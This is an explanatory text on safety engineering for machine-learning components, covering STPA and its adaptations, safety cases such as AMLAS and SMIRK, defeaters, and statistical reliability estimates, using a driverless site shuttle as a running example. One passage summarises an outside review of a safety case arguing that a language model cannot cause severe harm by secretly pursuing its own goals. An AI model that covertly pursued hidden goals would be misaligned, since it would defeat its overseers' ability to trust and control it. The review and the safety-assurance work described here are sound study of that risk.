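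### Adapting STPA to learned components

In the shuttle, the learned component only supplies feedback, and ordinary software decides when to brake. STPA is harder to apply when the learned component is the controller, as in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The resulting neural network turns observations directly into actions, so an analyst cannot find a separate braking rule or a variable that means "path clear".

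In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) deal with this by dividing the mission instead of the controller. They keep the first step of STPA and train the agent on the whole task, but then test it separately on each phase, looking for the four types of unsafe control action. They also disturb the tests with sensor noise, slow actuators, wind or fog to find out when unsafe actions occur. They use the results to limit where the agent may operate and to change its training, then repeat the analysis.

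Their demonstration used a simulated delivery drone in a forest. They divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. The drone got past a single tree in all 20 flights without wind. Its success rate fell to 95 percent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 percent at 9 and 40 percent at 18. It succeeded in 90 percent of flights with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Most failures occurred because the drone avoided the obstacle too weakly or, in the wind, sometimes too strongly.

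The evidence from Senczyszyn and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in and in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. Even in the windless flights, the drone came closer to the tree than 0.25 metres, the minimum distance set by one of their initial safety constraints. The sample is also small. After 20 successes in 20 flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They added wind and a penalty for flying too close to the tree when training the drone, but left the results for later work. They also didn't compare the method with a standard evaluation, so they haven't shown that it finds hazards ordinary testing would miss. RL-STPA also needs a trained agent and a simulator, so a team cannot use it on a system that is still a concept.

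The process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems (PHASE) extends STPA to the people and organisations that build and use a model. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon developed it in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) by applying STPA to three systems: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning agent that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. They met two reinforcement learning researchers monthly for eight months about the insulin system, and held eight interviews and a 15-person workshop about the image models.

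They found that the steps of STPA still applied but needed several changes. They added losses such as those of privacy and creative diversity to the usual injuries and damage. They drew the system boundary around development and use rather than around the model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns. They also let a component's role depend on its setting. For example, the sepsis model is an adviser when doctors are free to ignore it, but it is in effect a controller if the hospital requires them to act on its alarms. They also added loss scenarios in which the existing safeguards don't keep up with retraining, updates or wider use.

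One recurring cause was a missing feedback loop between the people who collected a dataset and the people who later trained a model on it. Another hazard was that a doctor could misread or overtrust an alarm and make a misdiagnosis. Testing the accuracy of the sepsis model alone would not reveal this. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, also argue that such risks often come from interactions between development choices and the context of use, rather than directly from a model's low performance. For the shuttle, PHASE would bring the team that orders the training images into the analysis. If nobody tells that team about near misses in the yard, it has no reason to order different images.

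The evidence for PHASE mostly shows that its developers could use it. The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Rismani and colleagues also taught the method to graduate students and used their feedback to refine the guideline. Their feedback is a reasonable test of whether the instructions are clear, but not of whether students who follow them find the hazards that matter.

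Hong and colleagues are more concerned with the effort STPA takes. They propose that a language model do much of the listing while developers choose what to pursue. They tried this with GPT-4o, a model since superseded, on an app that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 groups of stakeholders, they obtained 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model also suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard, and the team worked out designs for three of the hazards.

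Some of the results were useful. The team members say they would not otherwise have anticipated the hazard that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. When they analysed their own new monitoring dashboard, they realised that nothing ensured anybody would look at it. Other results are not hazards in the handbook's sense. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for instance, describes a missing part rather than a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues did not compare the list with one from experienced analysts, so it is unclear how much it left out. They also warn that developers may rely on the model too much, which seems likely when it produces a thousand hazards within minutes.

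### Objections to STPA

STPA does not estimate likelihood. Leveson and Thomas accept this and describe it as a worst-case method. They would say that a designer wants to prevent the brake controller from releasing the brakes in front of a person whether or not a collision is likely. This is a good reply early in a project, when any probability would be a guess. It is less helpful to a team that cannot fix everything. The handbook suggests ranking results by the losses they lead to, but on the shuttle nearly every serious result leads to death or injury. The team could rank these results by FMEA's risk priority number, but it would then be guessing at frequencies again. Without likelihoods, STPA cannot show that the remaining risk is tolerable, so approving the shuttle requires other evidence as well.

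The results also depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. The method tolerates some mistakes. For example, an analyst who labels a command as feedback will miss it in the third step, but should still find the same scenario in the fourth, under missing or late feedback. Leveson and Thomas also say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. This applies only to the types, not to the contexts, so an analyst who doesn't think of a crouching worker can fill in all four columns and still miss the control actions that would endanger her.

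Long lists come partly from trying to be thorough. If the shuttle has three commands, for braking, steering and opening the doors, the four types of unsafe control action give 12 entries. Four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark or whether passengers are standing, make 16 contexts and raise the total to 192. The handbook recommends starting with a few broad commands, adding detail only where needed, and linking every entry to a hazard. This works if the team is disciplined about it. Using a language model makes the problem worse in one respect, because it produces entries quickly but people still have to judge them.

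The most serious objection to using STPA on learned components is that it treats the model as a black box. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft's brake controller does not brake after landing because it receives no touchdown signal. Leveson and Thomas consider the scenario unfinished until the analyst explains why the signal is missing, and they suggest causes such as wheels hydroplaning on a wet runway or a filter delaying the wheel-speed reading. An analyst who writes "the camera model does not report the person" often cannot explain why, because nobody can identify the part of the network responsible.

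PHASE looks for causes in the training process, such as a dataset with too few images of dusk. RL-STPA tests the model without examining its internals and finds conditions in which it fails, although Senczyszyn and colleagues concede that these findings are statistical correlations, not explanations. A team can also use the control structure to rely less on what the model has learned. The bumper sensor protects a crouching worker even if the camera model fails to detect them. A requirement that the camera model detect people at dusk helps only if the model meets it, which the team needs test results to establish.

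## Safety cases: arguing from evidence that a learned system is safe enough

The shuttle's developers can learn what has to go right from a hazard analysis, and how well each part performs from tests. They still have to explain why those results are good enough for the shuttle to drive among people, and a safety case is that explanation, written so that somebody else can check it. According to Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), safety cases came about in response to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and many industries now use them, including rail, nuclear power and defence.

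### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is an assertion about the system, such as "the shuttle stops before it reaches anyone in its path". Evidence is factual material that supports a claim, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a claim. The context defines what a claim means and where it applies. An assumption is a claim the team makes without justifying it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use these terms in a set of templates for autonomous systems, which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's defence laboratory.

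A small part of the shuttle's case might look like this:

- **Claim 1:** The shuttle is acceptably safe for carrying workers around the site. *Context:* the fixed route, in daylight, at up to 10 km/h. *Assumption:* only trained workers enter the yard. *Argument:* the team deals with each hazard in turn.
  - **Claim 1.1:** The shuttle stops before it reaches anyone in its path.
    - **Claim 1.1.1:** The camera model detects a standing person from at least 4 metres. *Evidence:* tests on images from the site.
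    - **Claim 1.1.2:** The shuttle stops within 2.7 metres of a detection. *Evidence:* braking tests.
    - **Claim 1.1.3:** The bumper sensor keeps the brakes on while anyone is too low for the camera to see. *Evidence:* none yet.
  - **Claim 1.2:** The shuttle does not brake so hard that standing passengers fall. *Evidence:* none yet.

Engineers usually draw the tree as a diagram. In the widely used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is a "goal", a piece of evidence is a "solution", and a special mark shows that a goal is not yet fully supported.

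The team must also justify each step between levels, using what Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. Here the side claim must show that claims 1.1.1 to 1.1.3 together are enough to establish claim 1.1. They are not enough on ice, because if deceleration falls to 1 metre per second squared, the shuttle needs 5.2 metres to stop from 10 km/h and the camera model gives it only 4 metres. The team must either exclude ice from the context or add a claim about it.

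The tree has two main branches because the team identified two hazards in its STPA. If the team missed a third, the tree will have no branch for it, however good the evidence on the other two.

### AMLAS: a safety case for the learned component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. The method, developed at the University of York, has six stages. A team works through them alongside development and returns to earlier stages whenever a later one exposes a problem. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a tree with blanks that the team fills in from its own documents.

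| Stage | Main work | What the team must produce, besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the system needs from the component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | Translate those needs into terms that suit a model | Machine-learning safety requirements; results of checking them |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; a log of how the team made them; validation results |
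| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it internally | The model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that had no influence on training | Verification results and a log of the tests |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system and test the whole | Integration test results; a log of erroneous outputs |

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the early stages with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. In scoping, the team starts with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and combines it with the number of signs the car will pass, the number of video frames in which each sign appears and the car's braking distance. This produces three requirements that do not mention machine learning. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of frames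 within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At stage 2, these become a required mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Mean average precision is a standard measure that combines missed objects, false detections and errors of position. Because one score now represents three requirements, two detectors could both reach 0.90 while one misses more signs and the other reports more signs that aren't there. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect the team to show that a detector with this score also meets each original requirement.

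At stage 3, the data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For the shuttle, relevant images would be taken from the height of its camera, and a complete set would include every kind of weather and light in which it may run. A balanced set would have enough people in work clothes, and accurate labels would enclose the whole person. The team splits the data into development data, internal test data and verification data, and keeps the verification data away from the people who train the model.

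AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning in which training ends before use, so it only partly suits reinforcement learning. It also takes the whole system's safety requirements as given, and every AMLAS argument includes the explicit assumption that an earlier hazard analysis got them right.

### SMIRK: a complete public example

In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) published what they believe is the first completely open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. SMIRK is an emergency-braking prototype that runs only in a driving simulator. It brakes at full power when its radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than 4 seconds and a camera model classifies that object as a pedestrian.

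Borg and colleagues chose a deliberately simple setting: single-lane country roads in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The pedestrian must be upright, so the shuttle's crouching worker would be out of scope. Their analysis identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). They judged a missed pedestrian more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do nothing about an unexpected emergency stop.

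The camera model is YOLOv5s, a small, publicly available object detector with about 7.5 million parameters, which the team trained from scratch. A second network, part of a "safety cage", compresses and then reconstructs the part of the image around each detection. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, and SMIRK then ignores it for the rest of the encounter. The cage does this only for objects at least 10 metres away, because it was unreliable at close range.

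All the data came from the simulator. The team scripted 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and spheres, and divided the figures among the three datasets. The verification data therefore contained only people whom the model had never seen: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the model ran the verification on about 209,000 images, with these results:

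| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced twice the allowed number of false detections. Adding the safety cage brought false detections within the limit but raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues concluded that the complete component met every requirement.

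Their own results give two reasons to doubt this. The last limit in the table is 3 percent, but the written requirement allows only 1 percent, which the complete component exceeds. The average miss rate also hides a large difference between the three figures, since about 2,600 of the 2,927 misses were of the construction worker. Each figure walked the same routes, so the component must have missed him in more than 8 percent of the images taken within 50 metres, which is over the 7 percent limit. The detector alone hardly ever missed him. A separate requirement is that appearance should make no difference. Borg and colleagues analysed the child in detail as the most difficult case, but not the worker.

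SMIRK's safety cage causes more misses but reduces ghost braking, a trade-off that is defensible because the car has a driver. The shuttle is driverless, and most of the people it meets will be in work clothes, so the same safety cage could make it more dangerous.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. SMIRK never braked for a shape in the 13 scenarios designed to trigger false braking. Repeating all the scenarios with small random changes also gave satisfactory results.

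Borg and colleagues argue that this evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow setting, and note that even this setting required a large safety case. They acknowledge that the model saw very few kinds of object other than people, because everything in the simulator has to be scripted. All the shapes also had the same simplified radar signature, which may have affected the system tests. Borg and colleagues have not analysed how the case would carry over to a real vehicle, but expect the data and deployment stages to change most. SMIRK shows that a team other than AMLAS's developers can follow the method from start to finish, but not that following it makes a vehicle safer.

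### A preliminary case, when most of the evidence is missing

At TRL 4, the shuttle's developers have an unfinished model and few test results, but they can already write the tree and mark the claims that they cannot yet support. This is a preliminary safety case, and at this stage its gaps are the most useful part:

| Open claim | What the team has | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|
| The camera model detects a standing person from 4 metres | Results on simulated images and a few real ones | Photograph people in work clothes, in every light in which the shuttle will run |
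| The bumper sensor keeps the brakes on while anyone is too low for the camera to see | A written requirement without a range | Work out the range and choose a sensor |
| Only trained workers enter the yard | The site manager's opinion | Record who comes through the gate for two weeks |
| Staff check the camera's alignment before each trip | Nothing, as there are no trips yet | Write the procedure now and collect records during trials |

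If a gap would cost too much to fill, the team can change the claim or the design. For example, if it cannot afford to collect enough images of dusk, it could restrict the shuttle to the middle of the day. If the team found the same gap only after finishing the shuttle, it would have a strong incentive to judge the existing evidence adequate.

UK defence projects often divide a safety case into three parts, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as the requirements, the argument that the design meets them, and the argument that the system will remain safe in service. At TRL 4, the shuttle's team could write most of the first part and some of the second, but the third would be little more than a list of records to keep. Hawkins recommends writing the operational claims during design, even though the evidence for them, such as training records and audits, will not exist until people use the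 system.

Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, planned a case of this kind for a system that listens to emergency calls in Wales and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. They would start with a hazard analysis, use it to derive requirements for the AI system, and then test the system in a simulated call centre without connecting it to the live service. They noted that few callers report a cardiac arrest in Welsh, so the developers would need specific evidence that the system could handle such calls.

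Sujan and colleagues also suggest a more modest aim for a safety case, which is to make the system's risks explicit. The developer and regulator usually have to negotiate what counts as acceptably safe. Making risks explicit is a realistic aim for a preliminary case, which has too many open claims to justify letting the shuttle drive among workers.

### Defeaters and confidence

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim may be false or its support inadequate. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a log of a test in which the camera model failed to detect a person from 4 metres, when the claim is that it can. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim but leaves open whether it is true. For example, the test images may all show the same three employees.

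Hawkins asks developers to look for defeaters, which he calls challenges, each time they add a level to the tree. They can respond by showing that the challenge is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons to trust the disputed item, adding a claim about how people will operate the system, or monitoring for the problem in use. In his insulin pump example, the hazard log listed low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps showed that some patients are allergic to the materials, so the developers added a fourth hazard and a new branch to the argument.

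Developers should also keep a record of the challenges, or defeaters, that they have answered, so that readers can see what they considered. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for this, with entries for the affected claim, the severity of the problem, who reviewed it, when and where it arises, how the team is dealing with it and what risk remains. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers and often found partial safety cases with no defeaters. Its seven categories of defeater are based on only six safety arguments, so they are more useful as prompts than as a complete checklist.

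Remaining doubts should reduce confidence in the claim, but it is hard to say by how much. In the Adelard templates, a claim starts with a stated level of confidence, which might come from a statistical test. The team then lists the defeaters, judges how much doubt they add, and restates the claim with a revised level of confidence. A side claim must justify the method of revision. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this method is still a research topic. They say that in many cases a team will work on the defeaters until none seems significant and then describe its confidence as "adequate". They also require a separate claim that each piece of evidence is trustworthy, although they note that supporting evidence with more evidence could go on forever.

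Another approach is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose the claim is that the camera model detects people reliably at dusk, and the evidence is that it passed 20 staged encounters at noon. A model that is good at dusk might pass them with probability 0.90, and one that is poor at dusk with probability 0.85. The ratio is about 1.06, so the result hardly supports the claim. If the encounters were at dusk, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.10, giving a ratio of 9.

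These probabilities are guesses. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) used the same comparison but reported only verbal grades, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. NASA (2016) examined several proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that they could give implausible results. At TRL 4, a list of unresolved defeaters is more informative than a single confidence figure.

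### Confirmation bias and paper compliance

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had "missed the key dangers". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages reprinted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

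Leveson considers this a weakness of safety cases in general. Hawkins summarises the criticism in three points. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for support and overlook contrary evidence (confirmation bias). They often write the case after the design is complete, when it is too late for the case to change anything. And they may treat the document as the goal. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

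Leveson prefers deriving safety requirements during design to evaluating safety afterwards, according to an account of one of her talks in Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020). In a mailing-list discussion, she argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because nobody has to select what to show the regulator (Leveson, 2014). In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs would not also have this bias. The question is reasonable because, although a required process limits what a team can leave out, somebody still has to decide, for instance, whether a missed pedestrian scores 2 or 7 for occurrence in an FMEA.

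Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. Higher accident rates alone are weak evidence against safety cases, since offshore drilling is dangerous with or without one, and regulators have more reason to require one where the danger is greater.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that teams write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They add that, for most safety activities, nobody has established whether the activity works or is worth its cost. Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety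 cases.

One remedy is to increase confidence in a claim only as the team finds and answers reasons to doubt it. Hawkins's method works this way, although he has so far illustrated it only with the simplified insulin pump. The method requires developers to look for evidence that their system may be unsafe, but it also lets them decide which doubts are serious. A team that already believes its shuttle is safe may raise only the doubts it can easily answer.

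Independent review is meant to correct for that, but it can fail too. QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and *The Nimrod Review* held it partly responsible for the failure.

### How well reviewers find flaws

Barrett and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of an outside review. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a public safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers worked individually before discussing their findings so that they would not all follow the first idea. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion.

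The reviewers found serious problems. The case did not define "severe harm" or specify whether the system under assessment included tools and safeguards as well as the model. It also assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited a counterexample, the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone having to evade oversight. They also judged that the test results only weakly supported the claims about what the model could do in actual use.

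The review shows that outsiders can find important flaws in about four person-months, even though some of the six reviewers had never worked on a safety case. It does not show what proportion of the flaws they found, because the total is unknown. The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research.

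*LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do and may have to extract the argument from the documents. They may then focus on presentation and neglect the reasoning. Peer review of the SMIRK paper did not remove the mismatch between the 1 percent and 3 percent limits, even though a reader can find it by comparing two passages.

A better test is to plant known flaws and count how many the reviewers find. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) ran a similar test on AI reviewers, altering research papers so that their reasoning no longer held and checking whether the reviews changed. The AI reviewers failed to detect the faulty logic. Newer models may well do better, and a research paper is not a safety case, but the same procedure would work for human reviewers of safety cases.

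A team can also estimate how many flaws its reviewers have missed by comparing their lists. Borg and colleagues used this technique, called capture-recapture, when they inspected SMIRK's specifications. Suppose one reviewer of the shuttle's case finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found, so 10 is probably about half of the total, which gives 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, the true number will be higher.

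## Probabilistic methods: numbers from tests and numbers from expert judgement

No camera model detects a standing person every time, so the shuttle's developers need to estimate how often theirs fails before anyone can judge whether it is good enough. They might claim, for example, that it misses no more than 1 person in 10,000. They can get such a number by running tests and counting the misses. If they can't run enough tests, they can model how an accident would unfold and ask experts how likely each step is. Both methods produce a probability, but a miss rate measured over 30,000 encounters deserves more trust than one based on expert judgement.

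### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the camera model misses each person with the same probability *p*, independently of other encounters. It then gets through *n* encounters without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of *p* or more at 95 percent confidence, the team needs enough encounters to make a clean run at that rate no more than 5 percent likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

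For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the number of encounters is ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) = −2.9957 / −0.000100005, which rounds up to 29,956.

| Bound on the miss rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* failure-free tests, so a bound ten times lower needs about ten times as many tests. The exact formula behind this approximation gives the 14 percent failure rate that Senczyszyn and colleagues could not rule out after 20 failure-free drone flights.

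The 95 percent describes the test rather than the camera model. If the model's true miss rate were above the bound, fewer than 1 in 20 such tests would finish without a miss. A model that only just meets the target will usually fail. If it misses exactly 1 person in 10,000, it has a 5 percent chance of passing. To have a 90 percent chance, it would have to miss only about 1 in 280,000. The team could plan a longer test of about 47,400 encounters that allows one miss. It has to decide this in advance, because extending the test after each miss would invalidate the 95 percent.

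The formula depends on several assumptions that a prototype at TRL 4 is likely to break:

- **The trials are independent.** A video camera running at 30 frames per second records 30,000 frames in 17 minutes. If those frames show 100 people, and the model detects each person in all of their frames or in none, the team has 100 trials. A clean result then supports a bound of about 3 percent, not 1 in 10,000.
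- **The trials resemble real use.** Staged encounters with three employees at noon do not.
- **The system stays the same.** At one staged encounter every two minutes, eight hours a day, 29,956 encounters take 125 working days. Developers of a prototype will hardly leave the model alone for that long, and retraining it puts the earlier evidence in doubt.
- **Somebody notices every miss.** If an automatic labelling tool overlooks the same person as the camera model, the team counts a success.

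In the formula, the sample size that such methods need depends only on the size of *p*. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the large samples to the enormous number of possible images, but that number does not appear in the formula. The variety of possible images instead makes it hard for the team to tell whether its sample is representative.

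### From a miss rate to one in a billion

To convert a failure rate per encounter into a rate per hour, an assessor must know how often encounters occur. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a detector that fails on 1 obstacle in 1,000. The detector fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one every hour.

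Aviation's strictest limits on failure probability are far lower than either figure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. If each hour is a trial, the formula requires 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, which is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a fleet of a thousand.

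Engineers demonstrate this without testing the whole aircraft. Delseny and colleagues explain that engineers measure the failure rates of components in large-scale tests, then use methods such as fault trees to calculate how rarely those failures would combine. The result therefore depends on assumptions about how failures spread, and Delseny and colleagues know of no classical assessment that quantifies the uncertainty in its own result. Engineers instead make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, use several methods on the same system and revise the assessment after incidents, though the shuttle's developers cannot yet do the last of these.

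The shuttle doesn't necessarily need to meet an aircraft's safety target. Dong and colleagues list several principles for choosing a target, including the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They consider average human performance a promising benchmark for many learned systems. For the shuttle, that benchmark might come from the accident record of the vans that now carry workers around the site. Such records can contain too little data, a problem Dong and colleagues warn of for divers and remote operators who inspect underwater equipment.

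Inferring a model's error in use from its error on the training data does not work as a substitute for testing. Delseny and colleagues examine a theorem by Vapnik and Chervonenkis that limits the gap between the two errors. For a model with a complexity of 100,000 on the theorem's scale, keeping the gap to about 1 in 100,000 takes around 10¹⁵ samples. A test with no errors takes 299,572 samples to establish the same bound, because it concerns one finished model, while the theorem has to hold for every model that training could have produced. Both calculations assume that the samples come from the same distribution as real use. Delseny and colleagues found no solution for how to link error rates on a dataset to error rates in reality.

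The other shortcut is to read the camera model's confidence score as the probability that the model is right. A developer can easily scale a model's outputs to add up to 1, but this does not make them match observed frequencies. Delseny and colleagues describe ways to correct the scores with a separate dataset, which again has to resemble conditions in the yard.

### Weighting by the operational profile

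An overall miss rate depends on how often each condition occurs, so a team needs the operational profile as well as the test results. Suppose the company wants to run the shuttle in all weather, not just in daylight. It has watched the yard and tested the camera model in each condition:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
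| Dusk | 20% | 1% | 0.20% |
| Rain | 10% | 3% | 0.30% |
| **All** | 100% | | **0.57%** |

A simple average of the three miss rates would be 1.37 percent, and testing only on photographs from sunny afternoons would give an estimate of 0.1 percent. The weighted sum also shows where to work first, since rain accounts for a tenth of the encounters but more than half of the misses. If each miss rate came from 1,000 independent encounters and the shares were exact, the upper 97.5 percent confidence bound would be roughly 0.78 percent. The team has to redo the sum when the shares change.

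Dong and colleagues apply the same weighted sum to much smaller categories. They want to estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next random input wrong, and they also want to include evidence of robustness, meaning how well its answers hold up when an input changes slightly. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same label. To choose the size, find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that.
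2. Estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell by fitting a smooth distribution to data from operation.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of inputs, add up the results, and calculate an upper confidence bound.

In symbols, λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ, where λᵢ is the error rate in cell *i* and Opᵢ is that cell's share of the operational profile. The shuttle's table is this sum with three very large cells.

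Step 3 requires a correct label for every cell. If the labelled data in a cell all have the same label, the method uses that label. If their labels conflict, the method cautiously assumes that the classifier is always wrong in that cell. If a cell is empty, the method uses the label that the classifier predicts most often there.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on artificial datasets in which every input is a point in a square, divided into 62,500 or 250,000 cells:

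| Dataset | Error on the test set | Estimate from the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error directly estimates the same quantity, so a result almost ten times lower needs an explanation. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the robustness of these classifiers. The rule for empty cells probably contributes too. Where a classifier is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the method treats its wrong answer as the correct label and counts no errors. This would explain why the gap is largest for the sparse data, which is the kind of data an early project has.

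The confidence bounds also look too tight. For the main example, Dong and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899 percent. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which would make the bound about 0.88 percent. The published figures agree only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, not the variance.

Images have too many pixels to divide up in this way, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a sample of cells, each consisting of one image and its slightly altered copies. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model also learns from images altered to fool it. Adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5 to 16.3 percent but lowered the estimated probability of error from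 31.5 to 9.7 percent. Which model is better for a real camera depends on whether the camera's images vary as the altered copies do. The method assumes that all small alterations within a cell are equally likely, but rain on a lens alters an image in a particular way.

The case studies by Dong and colleagues include a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, and a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. For the underwater vehicle, adversarial training improved the estimated reliability. For the wheeled robot, it cut the average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and the team concluded that such a large loss can make a model less reliable overall. For the medical tool, which has only 11 inputs, their method gave an estimate equivalent to the one from plain random sampling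 of 100,000 cases. These studies show that the method runs on realistic systems, but they don't include a record of failures in use to compare with its predictions.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold. Developers often collect equal numbers of each type of object, so their data may not match the operational profile, and the estimates for different cells are unlikely to be independent. The method covers only classification, not where an object is, how it moves or when the model detects it. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues also removed images with more than one labelled object. The shuttle's developers care about position and delay as well as missed people, and their yard is sometimes crowded, so the method would cover only part of what they need.

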